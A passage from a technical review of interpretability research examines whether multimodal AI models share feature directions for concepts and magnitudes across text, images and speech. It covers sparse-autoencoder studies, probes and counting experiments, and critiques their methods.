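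Separate SAEs did best at finding captions, but this doesn't prove that the modalities have different directions, because the renumbering uses matched pairs to maximize correlation, which is close to what the retrieval test measures. Lee and colleagues also used the matched latents for steering. They identified the text latent for an object such as a bus, added the matching image latent's direction to pictures without buses, and searched for the nearest real pictures. This retrieved pictures of the right object more often than the other methods did. Adding the text latent's own direction to the same pictures would have shown how much the difference between the two directions matters.

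### Is the split in the model or in the SAE?

At least some of the split comes from the SAE. The cutoff can make a nearly neutral direction look specific to text, and changing the penalty produces many more shared latents from the same embeddings. Tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, give conflicting evidence about how much of the split the SAE causes. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, an ordinary SAE did badly when the shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities. Its latents matched the true pattern of activity with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. In Lee and colleagues' artificial data, an ordinary SAE handled identical directions well but had trouble when they were slightly different. The two experiments used different kinds of SAE and different data, so an ordinary SAE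 probably splits a common direction only in some conditions.

The cutoff can't explain why Lee and colleagues found different directions with two separate SAEs, but the modality gap might explain part of the difference. In the giraffe example, an SAE that used one latent per picture and had no constant term would learn the direction (1, 0, 1) for giraffes in images. The corresponding SAE for text would learn (0, 1, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.5, even though adding a giraffe has exactly the same effect in both modalities. Lee and colleagues' SAEs do have constant terms, which can absorb the part that all pictures have in common. But the constants need not absorb all of it, and any remainder would push the two directions apart.

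Lee and colleagues also prove that if matched embeddings are not identical, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption have the same activations on every concept. In the giraffe example, the only concept with different directions would be the constant 1 that every input has, which is in a different coordinate for each modality. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect different directions for giraffes, baseball or size.

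The two sides may also be describing the same embeddings in different ways. The size directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can each be written as a common part and a correction:

(1, 0) = 0.894 × (0.894, 0.447) + 0.447 × (0.447, −0.894)

(0.6, 0.8) = 0.894 × (0.894, 0.447) + 0.447 × (−0.447, 0.894)

An SAE could have two latents for size, one per modality, as Lee and colleagues propose. It could also have one shared latent along (0.894, 0.447) and a correction for each modality, which resembles the mixture of shared and one-modality latents in the aligned SAEs. Both versions reconstruct the embeddings exactly. Training an ordinary SAE will favor the version with two latents because it is sparser, with each input activating one latent instead of two. The number of latents depends on the SAE, but the cosine between the model's two size directions is 0.6 in either case.

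A researcher can estimate such a cosine without an SAE by subtracting the vectors for low examples of a quantity from those for high examples within each modality. The subtraction removes whatever all pictures or all captions have in common. In the giraffe example, it gives (0, 0, 1) for both modalities and a cosine of 1, so the apparent mismatch disappears. In the size example, subtracting the mouse from the elephant gives (4, 0) for text and (2.4, 3.2) for images, and the cosine is still 0.6. The method would therefore distinguish an offset between modalities from a difference in direction. None of these SAE studies tried this method on a quantity.

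The closest experiment, from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, edits a picture's embedding by adding all or part of a text embedding. For example, adding "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby should give a result close to a picture of a sapphire. Adding the whole text embedding moved CLIP's image embeddings outside the range of real ones, with a score of 0.97 on a measure where lower is better. Adding only the part that the shared latents represent reduced the score to 0.77, and in SigLIP2 it fell from 0.99 to 0.61. On a set of fashion images, adding only this part found the intended picture about as well as adding the whole embedding.

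That experiment leaves the direction of colour unclear, because a whole text embedding includes the part common to all captions. Subtracting the embedding of "a red stone" from that of "a blue stone" would remove that part before the edit. For size, the captions could be "a small dog" and "a large dog", and the pictures could show the same dog at two sizes against the same background. Comparing the directions estimated from two halves of the captions, and doing the same for the pictures, would show how much noise in each modality limits the cosine similarity.

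## Shared features in language models that take images or sound

Unlike CLIP and CLAP, a language model with an image encoder attached passes pictures and words through the same layers, so a picture of an elephant could activate a direction that the model learned from the word "elephant". Researchers have found many cases like this for animals and objects, but hardly any for quantities. They have also found latents that are active in both modalities but respond to unrelated things in each.

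### How a picture can activate a text feature

In the simplest design, the connector multiplies the image encoder's vector v for each patch of a picture by a matrix W, and the language model receives Wv. Training only requires the model to predict the text that goes with the picture, so Wv doesn't have to resemble any word's embedding. But a model already trained on text has directions that make particular words more likely, and training can improve the predictions by adjusting W until patches showing an elephant have a large component along the direction for "elephant".

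The same could happen with size. Suppose the encoder represents size along (0, 1), while the language model represents the size of things mentioned in text along (1, 0). A patch showing something of size 3 has the vector (0, 3). If W has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), it swaps the two coordinates, and the language model receives (3, 0), just as it would from text about something of size 3. If W leaves the vector at (0, 3), later layers that read only the first coordinate won't detect the size. Further training could change those layers to read size from both coordinates.

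Developers influence the amount of sharing when they choose which parts to train. If they keep the language model's weights fixed, a picture can affect the output only through pathways that already exist for text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues explain in a write-up of work in progress that LLaVA's developers also fine-tuned the language model on pictures paired with instructions. LLaVA could therefore have learned to reuse the text pathways or to process pictures through separate ones.

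### Text latents that respond to pictures

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early report of shared features. It described SAE features in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that were active both on text about something and on pictures of it.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small open model, a version of LLaVA built on Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters (learned weights). They took SAEs trained on the original, text-only Gemma-2B and ran them on the vectors at the LLaVA model's 576 image positions, using 100 small photographs for each of 100 labels. The table gives the description of the most common latent for three labels and the number of photographs, out of 100, in which it appeared.

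| Photographs of | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | recipes and server deployment (30) | a book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | underwater animals (88) | oceanic fauna (77) |
| Skyscrapers | property listings (11) | magnification and inspection (32) | buildings (68) | buildings (87) |
| Clouds | possessive pronouns (4) | weather (24) | aerial activities (62) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

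Chen and colleagues removed every latent that occurred more than 1,000 times, so the marine latents can't be active on everything. By layer 10, directions learned from text alone responded to relevant pictures.

At layer 12, the second most common latent for photographs of clouds was one for cloud computing, which appeared in 89 of the 100 photographs. A cloud in the sky looks nothing like a data centre, so the connection probably comes from the word "cloud". This suggests that a picture can activate a word along with meanings that don't apply to the picture. If photographs of big objects activated a latent for "large", researchers should check whether it also responds to phrases such as "by and large", where "large" doesn't refer to size.

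A classifier that used these latents to label the photographs did almost as well as LLaVA's image encoder. It worked better when Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was active, not how strongly. Knowing which latents are active may be enough to name an object, but a test of magnitude also needs their activation strengths.

Anthropic returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a post about preliminary work on pictures made of text. ASCII art is drawn with keyboard characters, and SVG describes a drawing in code, such as a circle with a given centre and radius. As quoted by Willison (2025), the post reports that one feature was active on eyes in an ASCII face, in SVG code and in prose in several languages. Other features were active on mouths, ears, dogs and cats. Their activity depended on the surrounding drawing as well as on the characters.

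The model received all of these as text, although Anthropic calls them different modalities. The features therefore connect different ways of depicting an eye in text, but they don't connect text to an image encoder. SVG would still be useful for studying size, because the size of a shape in the drawing can change while the numeral that describes it stays the same. A circle with a radius of 10 spans the full width of a canvas 20 units wide, but only a tenth of the width of a canvas 200 units wide. A latent for size in the drawing should respond more strongly to the first, while a latent for the number 10 should respond equally to both.

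### Alignment in the first layer

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* tests alignment without an SAE, by optimizing an image so that its vector resembles that of a word. The optimization starts with a grey image and runs for 600 steps on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers take the model's vector at one layer and subtract the average vector of 100 other words. For an image, they subtract the vector of a plain grey image from each patch's vector and average the results, giving more weight to patches near the centre and to patches that already resemble the word.

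Adjusting pixels in this way can produce meaningless patterns that happen to suit one model. To discourage this, the researchers build the image from layers of coarse and fine detail, and repeatedly shift it and add noise. GPT-5 is the separate model that has to recognize the result.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognized just over half of the animals, 70 per cent of the seasons, about half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. The question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image", which helps a lot with seasons because there are only four. Without this hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at every layer.

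Many of the images contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it. The researchers didn't count these images, so we don't know how much of the success came from aligning a word with a picture of writing. This could be a minor complication for animals and seasons, but it would be a serious one for size, because an image containing the word "huge" doesn't have to show anything large.

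Earlier studies had found that text and images align only in the middle and late layers. One of them, by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), measured how well SAEs trained on text could reconstruct the vectors of ordinary pictures. These findings may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Some image could match "dolphin" at layer 1 even if most photographs of dolphins activate other directions there. This would fit the recipes and book titles that Chen and colleagues found in early layers.

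The new paper also includes a small test with 100 ordinary photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma, the word "apple" was more similar to the photographs of apples than to those of oranges, and the reverse was true for "orange". In roughly layers 15 to 22, however, both words were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. The synthesized images also became almost unrecognizable at layers 15 and 20. A repeat of the test with animals showed no such collapse in InternVL 3 8B, a model twice the size. In Gemma, a cosine between a word and a picture therefore means little by itself, and a comparison that fails at one layer may succeed at another.

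### Active in both modalities, but with what meaning?

Some researchers train one SAE on a multimodal model and count the latents that respond to both text and images. The count depends heavily on how they decide whether the two responses mean the same thing.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5. They asked the model questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, then gave it a picture of a clock and asked for a description. For nearly every class they examined, the most active 1 per cent of latents overlapped considerably between the two conditions. But they recorded the latents for the picture while LLaVA was writing its answer, not at the positions of the image patches. If the answer mentioned a clock, the comparison was partly between two texts about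 clocks. Olson and colleagues describe the result as qualitative. They could quantify it by comparing the overlap for matching classes with the overlap for mismatched ones, such as a text about clocks and a picture of a whale.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 5,000 latents from layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, wrote one description of a latent from the five images that activated it most and another from the five texts that activated it most. Lanza and colleagues counted a latent as multimodal if the two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in the text encoders of both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. They found 2,291 textual latents, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones.

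Of the 249 latents whose descriptions Lanza and colleagues compared, 223 counted as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 did at 0.9. The method may make the descriptions more alike than they should be, because LLaVA-72B received each image with its question and answer, and each text with its image. This gave it more context, but a description meant to be based on one modality could include information from the other.

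In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each latent, they collected the image regions and caption words that activated it most. One model described each image region. A language model then summarized the region descriptions and the caption words separately and scored how well the two summaries agreed. Liao and colleagues counted any score above zero as agreement.

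They compared an ordinary Top-K SAE with a structured one, which divides each image into regions using the patches' positions and how strongly the model's attention links them. During training, one penalty discourages a latent from being active in several regions, and another encourages the patches within a region to use the same few latents.

At layer 15 of the model, 68 per cent of the ordinary SAE's interpretable latents responded to both modalities, but the summaries agreed for only 32 per cent of those. With the structured SAE, agreement rose to 35 per cent, and it also rose at the other layers. Liao and colleagues present this as better alignment between modalities, but the structured SAE had fewer latents that responded to both. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all interpretable latents that responded to both modalities with the same apparent meaning.

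| Layer | Ordinary SAE: both modalities (%) | Ordinary SAE: both, and summaries agree (%) | Structured SAE: both modalities (%) | Structured SAE: both, and summaries agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 23 | 72 | 24 |
| 10 | 77 | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| 15 | 68 | 22 | 40 | 14 |
| 20 | 66 | 20 | 55 | 18 |

The share of latents with an agreed meaning fell at three of the four layers. The structured SAE seems to work mainly by turning latents with mixed meanings into image-only latents.

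Some latents responded to very different things in pictures and in text. One responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire", and another to city skylines and to descriptions of Pomeranians. A study that counted every latent active in both modalities as shared would have included both. There were also clear matches, such as a latent for dogs in pictures and in text.

Liao and colleagues also measured monosemanticity, the degree to which a latent responds to only one thing. Their score depends on how similar the inputs that activate a latent are, as measured by SigLIP2. For latents active in both modalities at layer 15, the ordinary SAE scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, and the structured SAE scored 0.518 and 0.881. Liao and colleagues infer that single-meaning concepts are harder to learn from images. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because SigLIP2 places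 any two pieces of caption text closer together than any two image regions. The score for randomly chosen inputs in each modality would show how much of the gap comes from SigLIP2.

None of these methods would reliably identify a magnitude latent, because they describe each latent only from the inputs that activate it most. As with the MusicGen features, those inputs can't show whether activation rises gradually with a quantity.

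### Text and speech in one model

In some text-to-speech models, a single language model processes both text and sound. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, whose language model has half a billion parameters. The language model receives an instruction and the text to be spoken, then generates speech tokens that each cover 40 milliseconds. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents at several layers.

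They classified each latent by the 20 positions where it was most active. A latent counted as audio if at least 80 per cent of these were speech tokens, as text if at most 20 per cent were, and as mixed otherwise. Mixed latents made up 47 per cent of the list at layer 12 but only 4 per cent at layer 20, where most latents responded to audio. The model therefore seems to combine text and speech in its middle layers and use later layers mainly to produce sound.

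Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a one-sentence label for each latent from its five strongest activations. Using only the label, Gemini then scored other passages and one-second clips, some that had activated the latent and some that had activated different latents. The researchers report the AUROC, the probability that an example from the first group scores higher than one from the second, which would be 0.5 with guessing.

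| Type of latent | AUROC at layer 20 | Range across the layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Audio | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Labels for mixed latents were the hardest to verify, and at some layers they were hardly better than guessing. Koriagin and colleagues think this is because mixed latents more often combine several properties of text and sound. Gemini's ability to interpret audio could also be part of the problem, since the audio labels scored poorly too. Because the same model wrote and scored the labels, a mistake it makes consistently could raise the scores.

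A few mixed latents were much clearer. One responded to the word "middle" in both writing and speech, with an AUROC of 1.0, and another responded to stutters in both. These latents connect written language with its pronunciation. This differs from connecting the word "loud" with a loud sound, because a model can learn which syllables correspond to "middle" without representing any property that the word describes.

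One latent, which Gemini had labelled "speech-rate variation", did control a quantity. Steering along it in one direction lengthened the speech from an average of 3.96 seconds to 10.57, and steering in the other direction shortened it to 2.75, while the words stayed the same. Slowing the speech had a larger effect than speeding it up, as with tempo in MusicGen. The researchers steered with the SAE's edited reconstruction, but reconstruction error can't explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

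Koriagin and colleagues changed only the vectors for speech, so their experiment doesn't show whether the latent also responds to written descriptions of speed. The prompt comparison suggested for MusicGen would work here too. An experimenter could give the model the instructions "speak slowly" and "speak quickly" and check whether the latent's activation differs between them before the model generates any speech.

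### Is language the common code?

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader explanation of why modalities might have similar representations and compares it with two others.

| Hypothesis | What it compares | Kind of sharing it claims | Source of the common structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platonic | Separately trained models | Same relations | The statistics of the world |
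| Semantic hub | Kinds of input within one model | Same use | A hub organized around language |
| Wittgensteinian | Separately trained models | Same relations | The structure of language |

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one is trained only on images and another only on text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. The evidence is that the models represent the same items as similar, which they can do without sharing any feature directions. The co-activation that Cornet and colleagues found between DINOv2 and BERT is the sort of result we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

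Wu and colleagues proposed the semantic hub hypothesis, that language acts as a hub for other kinds of input within a single model. Their main evidence comes from interventions, so they make the stronger claim that the model uses the shared representations in the same way. The latents studied here partly fit the hypothesis. A latent for cloud computing also activates on photographs of clouds, which suggests that images pass through representations of words, and the mixed latents in CosyVoice3 are most common in the middle layers. But Liao and colleagues found many latents that respond only to images, and Gemma's alignment broke down in the middle layers, where we would expect a hub to be.

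Zhang and colleagues object that the endpoint of convergence under the Platonic hypothesis can't be observed, and that its usual measures can't be used to tell which modality is moving towards the other. They propose that the other modalities converge on the structure of language. They tested 22 vision models, 29 language models and 7 models of point clouds (sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes), ranging from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters.

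Their measure starts with a picture, say of an elephant, and finds the ten captions most similar to its own. It then takes the pictures that belong to those captions and lists the ten pictures most similar to each. The attempt succeeds if the elephant picture is on one of the lists. Comparing pictures first and captions second can give a different success rate.

Over 1,024 pictures with text, the rate was 57.7 per cent with language first and 56.6 per cent with vision first. If the two sets of similarities were unrelated, the rate would be about 9 per cent. Vision and language therefore agree substantially, although choosing the best pair of layers for each pair of models will have raised the agreement somewhat. The two rates differ by only about one percentage point, or roughly ten pictures. The rate was higher with language first in 83 per cent of the 638 pairs of models.

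Zhang and colleagues interpret this as movement towards language, but their own simulations show that a difference in how tightly the items cluster is enough to produce it. Their proof that the measure can be asymmetric uses two arbitrary lists of six numbers, which aren't converging but still give success rates of 5 in 6 one way and 3 in 6 the other. Showing convergence would require measuring models repeatedly during training, which they leave for future work.

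They see tight clustering as part of the explanation, because language compresses experience into a limited set of symbols. On this view, the simulations explain the result rather than undermine it. But the account also predicts that point clouds, the least compact modality, should show a bigger difference with language than with vision, and the measured differences were 3.0 percentage points with language and 4.6 with vision. Captions may also cluster tightly because they are short and leave out most of what a picture shows. Repeating the test with long, detailed descriptions would help separate the effect of language from that of brevity.

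Zhang and colleagues checked this by varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 50, and report that the difference always had the same sign. However, their proof shows that the two success rates must be equal with one neighbour if every item has a unique nearest neighbour, so the check is more informative for larger numbers of neighbours.

Other findings limit any claim of general convergence. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that similarity between models depends on how much information their data share and on what the models are trained to do. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kabra and colleagues that found almost random similarity between some modalities. Zhang and colleagues treat these findings as conditions on when convergence occurs, which is reasonable but makes the hypotheses harder to test unless the conditions are stated in advance.

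Even complete agreement about nearest neighbours would be little evidence about how magnitude is represented, because the captions nearest to "a huge elephant" will mostly be about elephants of any size.

### Small models and frontier systems

The language models in Zhang and colleagues' study have up to 72 billion parameters but process only text. Most experiments inside open multimodal models used far smaller ones: half a billion parameters in CosyVoice3, 2 billion and 4 billion in the two Gemma models, and 7 or 8 billion in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL 3 and LLaVA-NeXT. Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, and Anthropic has not published its size.

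It is unclear whether frontier systems would share more features or fewer. A larger model has room for separate text and image versions of every concept, but it may also be better at finding what the two have in common. Frontier systems can also differ in how they are trained. The mechanism described at the start of this section depends on a language model that learned from text before it received any images. A model trained on text, images and sound together from the start would have no existing text features for images to activate, and would have to develop features for all three at once.

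## Whether magnitude carries over from one modality to another

If a model uses one direction for number in both text and pictures, and it can count 75 letters in a string, it should also be able to count 75 objects in a picture, even if none of its training pictures contained that many. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. Their small model could not name any number beyond those in its training pictures, but it could often tell whether a picture and a string contained the same number of items. There is less evidence about pairs of different quantities, such as loudness and size, and most of it comes from tests of whether models match sounds with words and pictures as people do.

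### Counting stones beyond the training range

Pang and colleagues trained their model from scratch, so they knew which quantities it had encountered. It has an image encoder and a language model with two layers each, and its vectors have only 32 entries. The model had to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards, which have 19 × 19 positions for black and white stones. The numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30, so the total did not determine the answer.

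The language model first learned to count the letter c in 361-character strings containing up to 99 c's. Pang and colleagues then trained the whole model on boards with 0 to 49 black stones, while continuing to train it on strings. The model learned to answer "75" after a string with 75 c's, but it never trained on a board with 75 stones. It writes numbers one digit at a time, so it didn't need a new symbol for 75.

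The model counted strings of up to 99 letters and boards of up to 49 stones with 100 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to 0 per cent for boards with 50 to 99 stones. Most wrong answers were 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or blank. Counting in text also failed just past the end of its training range, at 100 letters, so the model had not learned a general rule for counting in either modality.

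This is good evidence against complete sharing in this model. If the model represented counts from pictures and strings along the same direction and on the same scale, a picture of 75 stones would put it in a state for which it already gives the correct number. The two representations might still match up to 49. For example, the picture representation might stop rising at 49, the highest value it was trained on, which would explain why the model so often answered 49.

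### What the probes recovered

To test whether the image encoder represented every stone, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe on boards with up to 49 stones. The probe uses the vector for one board position to classify whether that position contains a black stone. When the researchers applied it to all 361 positions and added up the positive results, the total was almost exactly right for boards with up to 120 stones. Similar probes were 100 per cent accurate at every layer of the language model, and the researchers conclude that magnitude is preserved throughout the network.

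The probe shows less than that, because the researchers did the counting. A position with a black stone looks much the same whether the board has 20 stones or 120, so a stone detector trained on sparse boards should work on crowded ones. It might even work on a network with random weights, since each stone fills exactly one of the encoder's patches. The result shows that the encoder retains information about the stones, but not that any vector in the model represents their number.

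A number direction would be easy for the model to form from these vectors. If we add the probe's raw scores for all positions, without first turning them into yes-or-no decisions, we get

Σ(w·zᵢ + c) = w·(Σzᵢ) + 361c,

where zᵢ is the vector for position i. The right-hand side is a linear readout of the summed vectors, so their sum moves along w as the number of stones rises. Attention could produce an average of the vectors, which is this sum divided by 361. To find out whether the model does so, we would have to probe a single vector for the total, such as the one from which the model produces its answer.

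An intervention shows that the model uses the stone vectors. Pang and colleagues hid one to five stones from the attention mechanism on boards with up to 49. The answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden, though accuracy dropped to 73–77 per cent when they hid five. This shows where the count comes from, but hiding stones is close to taking them off the board, whereas steering along a number direction would change the count with the stones still in place.

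### Comparing numbers without naming them

In a second task, the model received a board and a string and had to answer "True" if the board had as many black stones as the string had c's, and "False" otherwise. The two counts were equal in half of the pairs. The training boards again had at most 49 stones.

Pang and colleagues report an accuracy above 70 per cent for boards with 50 to 99 stones, the range in which the model never named the number correctly. Accuracy began to fall in the middle of this range, and from 100 to 120 it was no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model would score 70 per cent if it answered 40 per cent of the pairs reliably and guessed on the rest. The significance of the score also depends on how much the numbers in the unequal pairs differed. A rough sense of amount is enough to tell 75 stones from 20 letters, but telling 75 from 74 takes an exact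 count.

A model can make such comparisons without a common direction. Suppose it represents counts in strings along (1, 0) and counts in pictures along (0, 1). A string with 75 letters then gives (75, 0), and a board with 75 stones gives (0, 75). If a later layer adds these vectors and takes the dot product of the sum with (1, −1), it gets 0, which means the counts are equal. With 60 letters it gets −15. A layer that names numbers using only the first coordinate would get 0 for any board shown without a string. Training could separately teach the model to name numbers up to 49 from the second coordinate, and the model would then behave much as Pang and colleagues observed.

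The model may be able to make the comparison without counting. Attention can average over positions, so the model could compare the share of the board filled by stones with the share of the string made up of c's. A Go board has 361 positions, and the strings used for counting have 361 characters. If the comparison strings were equally long, 75 stones and 75 c's would both give a share of 21 per cent. Using strings of different lengths would help show whether the model compares shares or numbers.

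The table sets these results against the five senses of sharing.

| Relation | Evidence from the small model |
|---|---|
| Co-activation | None |
| Same direction | None |
| Transfer | None between modalities; the picture probe works on pictures with more stones |
| Same relations | Some, since the comparisons require the two scales to line up at least roughly |
| Same use | Partial: the model can compare the two counts, but above 49 it can name only the one from text |

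### Separate circuits for pictures and text

Pang and colleagues explain their results with the "fractured magnitude hypothesis", the idea that these models learn separate number spaces for pictures and text. Their main evidence comes from attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions. For each example, they removed heads from the language model one at a time to find the smallest set needed for a correct answer. Across 6,400 examples, the sets for counting stones and counting letters had no head in common 73.58 per cent of the time.

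This figure should be compared with chance. According to the paper's appendix, the language model has four heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task depended on one head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75 per cent of the time. The result would be more striking if each task needed more heads, because the two sets would then overlap more often by chance.

Completely separate heads could still write to the same direction. One head might collect information from board positions and another from characters, and both could add their result along (1, 0). Pang and colleagues infer separate subspaces from separate heads, but to establish that, they would have to compare the vectors the heads write. The failure to name 50 to 99 stones is better evidence for their hypothesis than the separate heads are.

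### Counting in larger models

Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. It counted letters well, and its wrong answers were often off by exactly one. Its accuracy at counting stones fell quickly above 5 and approached zero by 15, with wrong answers scattered widely above and below the true count. A probe again recovered the number of stones position by position, with an average error below 0.1, and the probe's accuracy stayed above 99 per cent through the first 40 layers of the language model.

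Pang and colleagues take this as confirmation that more training data alone won't solve the problem. But Qwen3-VL's training range is unknown, so this experiment can't test whether the model can name numbers that were missing from its training pictures. They also used only probes to test how it represents magnitude, so the evidence that a model can compare numbers without being able to name them comes entirely from the small model.

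In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report much better counting. They tested seven models on 10,800 artificial pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures and dots. The four best models, which included two smaller versions of Qwen3-VL, were right 86 per cent of the time for 5 to 20 objects. But the task was easier. The models chose from 12 numbers, and the only options between 7 and 29 were 11 and 18, so a rough estimate was often enough. The pictures also had no objects of another colour to ignore.

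For each layer, Fu and colleagues averaged the patch vectors and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the 12 numbers a picture showed. The classifiers succeeded from the early layers of the image encoder onward, in strong and weak models alike. In the last layers of the language model, they could still identify the number in the strong models but did much worse in the weak ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how they turn the visual information into an answer, and describe this evidence as correlational.

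The classifiers could have learned area instead of number, because Fu and colleagues trained them on dots of a fixed size, so the total coloured area rose with every added dot. Running the same classifiers on the benchmark's pictures with constant total area would be a fairly strict test. Training new classifiers on those pictures would not be, because each object shrinks as the number rises, so a classifier could infer the number from the size of a single object. The weaker models may have used this cue themselves, since their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on the constant-area pictures than on the ordinary ones.

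### Number order in text and counting skill

Fu and colleagues also tested whether models that represent numbers in text in a more orderly way count better in pictures. They gave each language model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100, took the vectors from layer 12, and found the axis along which these vectors varied most. The table compares the order of the numbers along this axis with counting accuracy.

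| Model | Counting accuracy (%) | Rank correlation of numbers with axis | Fit to a logarithmic scale (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 20.4 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| InternVL3-1B | 15.6 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The four models that count best all have an orderly, compressed number axis, but better order doesn't always go with better counting. InternVL3-1B counts worst despite having its numbers in fairly good order, and LLaVA-OneVision has the best order but counts worst of the top four. The rank correlation between the first two columns of figures is about 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with only seven models. The strong models also tend to be newer and larger, and either difference could improve both text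 and vision without any link between the two.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 show a further problem with the method. The model's main axis accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the vectors but ordered the numbers poorly. That axis must mainly reflect something other than the numbers' values, and another axis might order them better, as AlQuabeh and colleagues' results suggest.

A more direct test would compare the two kinds of vector inside the same language model. Fu and colleagues have vectors for written numbers and for pictures of 1 to 100 objects, and they could take both from layer 12 of most of these models. They could then subtract each modality's mean, fit a probe on the written numbers, and apply it to the pictures to see whether the number direction transfers. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report this test.

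### Moving a number between a picture and a text

Several studies have changed a model's count by transferring internal vectors, but only from one picture to another. *Counting Circuits* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 pairs of dot pictures. The pictures in each pair had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. Copying the image vectors from one picture's run into the other's changed the answer when done in the earlier layers. This effect dropped sharply from layer 15 onward, and the last position of the prompt became more important, peaking at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar sequence in other models, with image vectors affecting the count in early and middle layers but not in later ones.

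These results suggest trying the same transfer between modalities at the last position of the prompt. When Qwen2.5-VL counts words in a sentence, the count probably also has to reach that position before the model can answer. An experimenter could ask how many apples there are, first with a sentence listing three and then with a picture of five. They could then replace the sentence run's value along a number direction with the picture run's value. If the model then answered "five", it would be using that direction for both pictures and text.

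How much a successful transfer shows would depend on the layer. In *Counting Circuits*, the correct number enters the model's top ten predictions for the next token between layers 19 and 26. A successful transfer at layer 23 might therefore move only the word "five", which the model has to produce in both cases. Success at around layer 15, before the number reaches the top ten, would be more informative, especially if the transferred value also changed the answer to a different question, such as whether there are enough apples for four people.

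*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to an intervention across modalities. It uses SAEs, linear probes and differences between average vectors to find directions for counting, spatial relations, objects and attributes in text-only language models. It then adds these directions to multimodal models that are answering questions about pictures. The paper reports that text representations can steer visual understanding.

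However, a direction for counting is different from a direction for number. If an image shows five objects, steering towards counting might make a model process them more carefully, which should correct an answer of 6 as readily as an answer of 4. Steering towards a larger number should raise both answers. Better accuracy would therefore suggest that text and vision share something about the task of counting, but not necessarily a direction for number.

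### Sounds that suggest a size

People often match different quantities across the senses, for instance by pairing a loud sound with a large object. Psychologists call these pairings crossmodal correspondences. *A Multimodal Symphony* (2025) uses Spence's definition of them as reproducible mappings between perceptual dimensions of different senses. *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) lists several, including high pitch with small size, high pitch with light shades, and open vowels with large size.

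Sound symbolism is the related tendency to connect the sound of a word with its meaning. In the best-known example, people see a jagged figure and a rounded one and hear that one is "kiki" and the other "bouba". About 95 per cent call the jagged one "kiki". Magnitude symbolism is the same tendency applied to size. In an experiment that Sapir published in 1929, people judged that an unfamiliar object called "mal" was larger than one called "mil".

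People could match "mal" with large things without any general sense of "more". In *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, Loakman, Li and Lin (2024) attribute the effect to how the length of the vocal tract affects sound, which leads people to associate vowels with more high-frequency energy with small things. Frequency is closer to Stevens's "what kind" scales than to his "how much" scales. But the open vowel in "mal" also tends to be louder and longer than the vowel in "mil". To test for a common "more", an experimenter would have to equalize loudness and duration first, then vary them separately.

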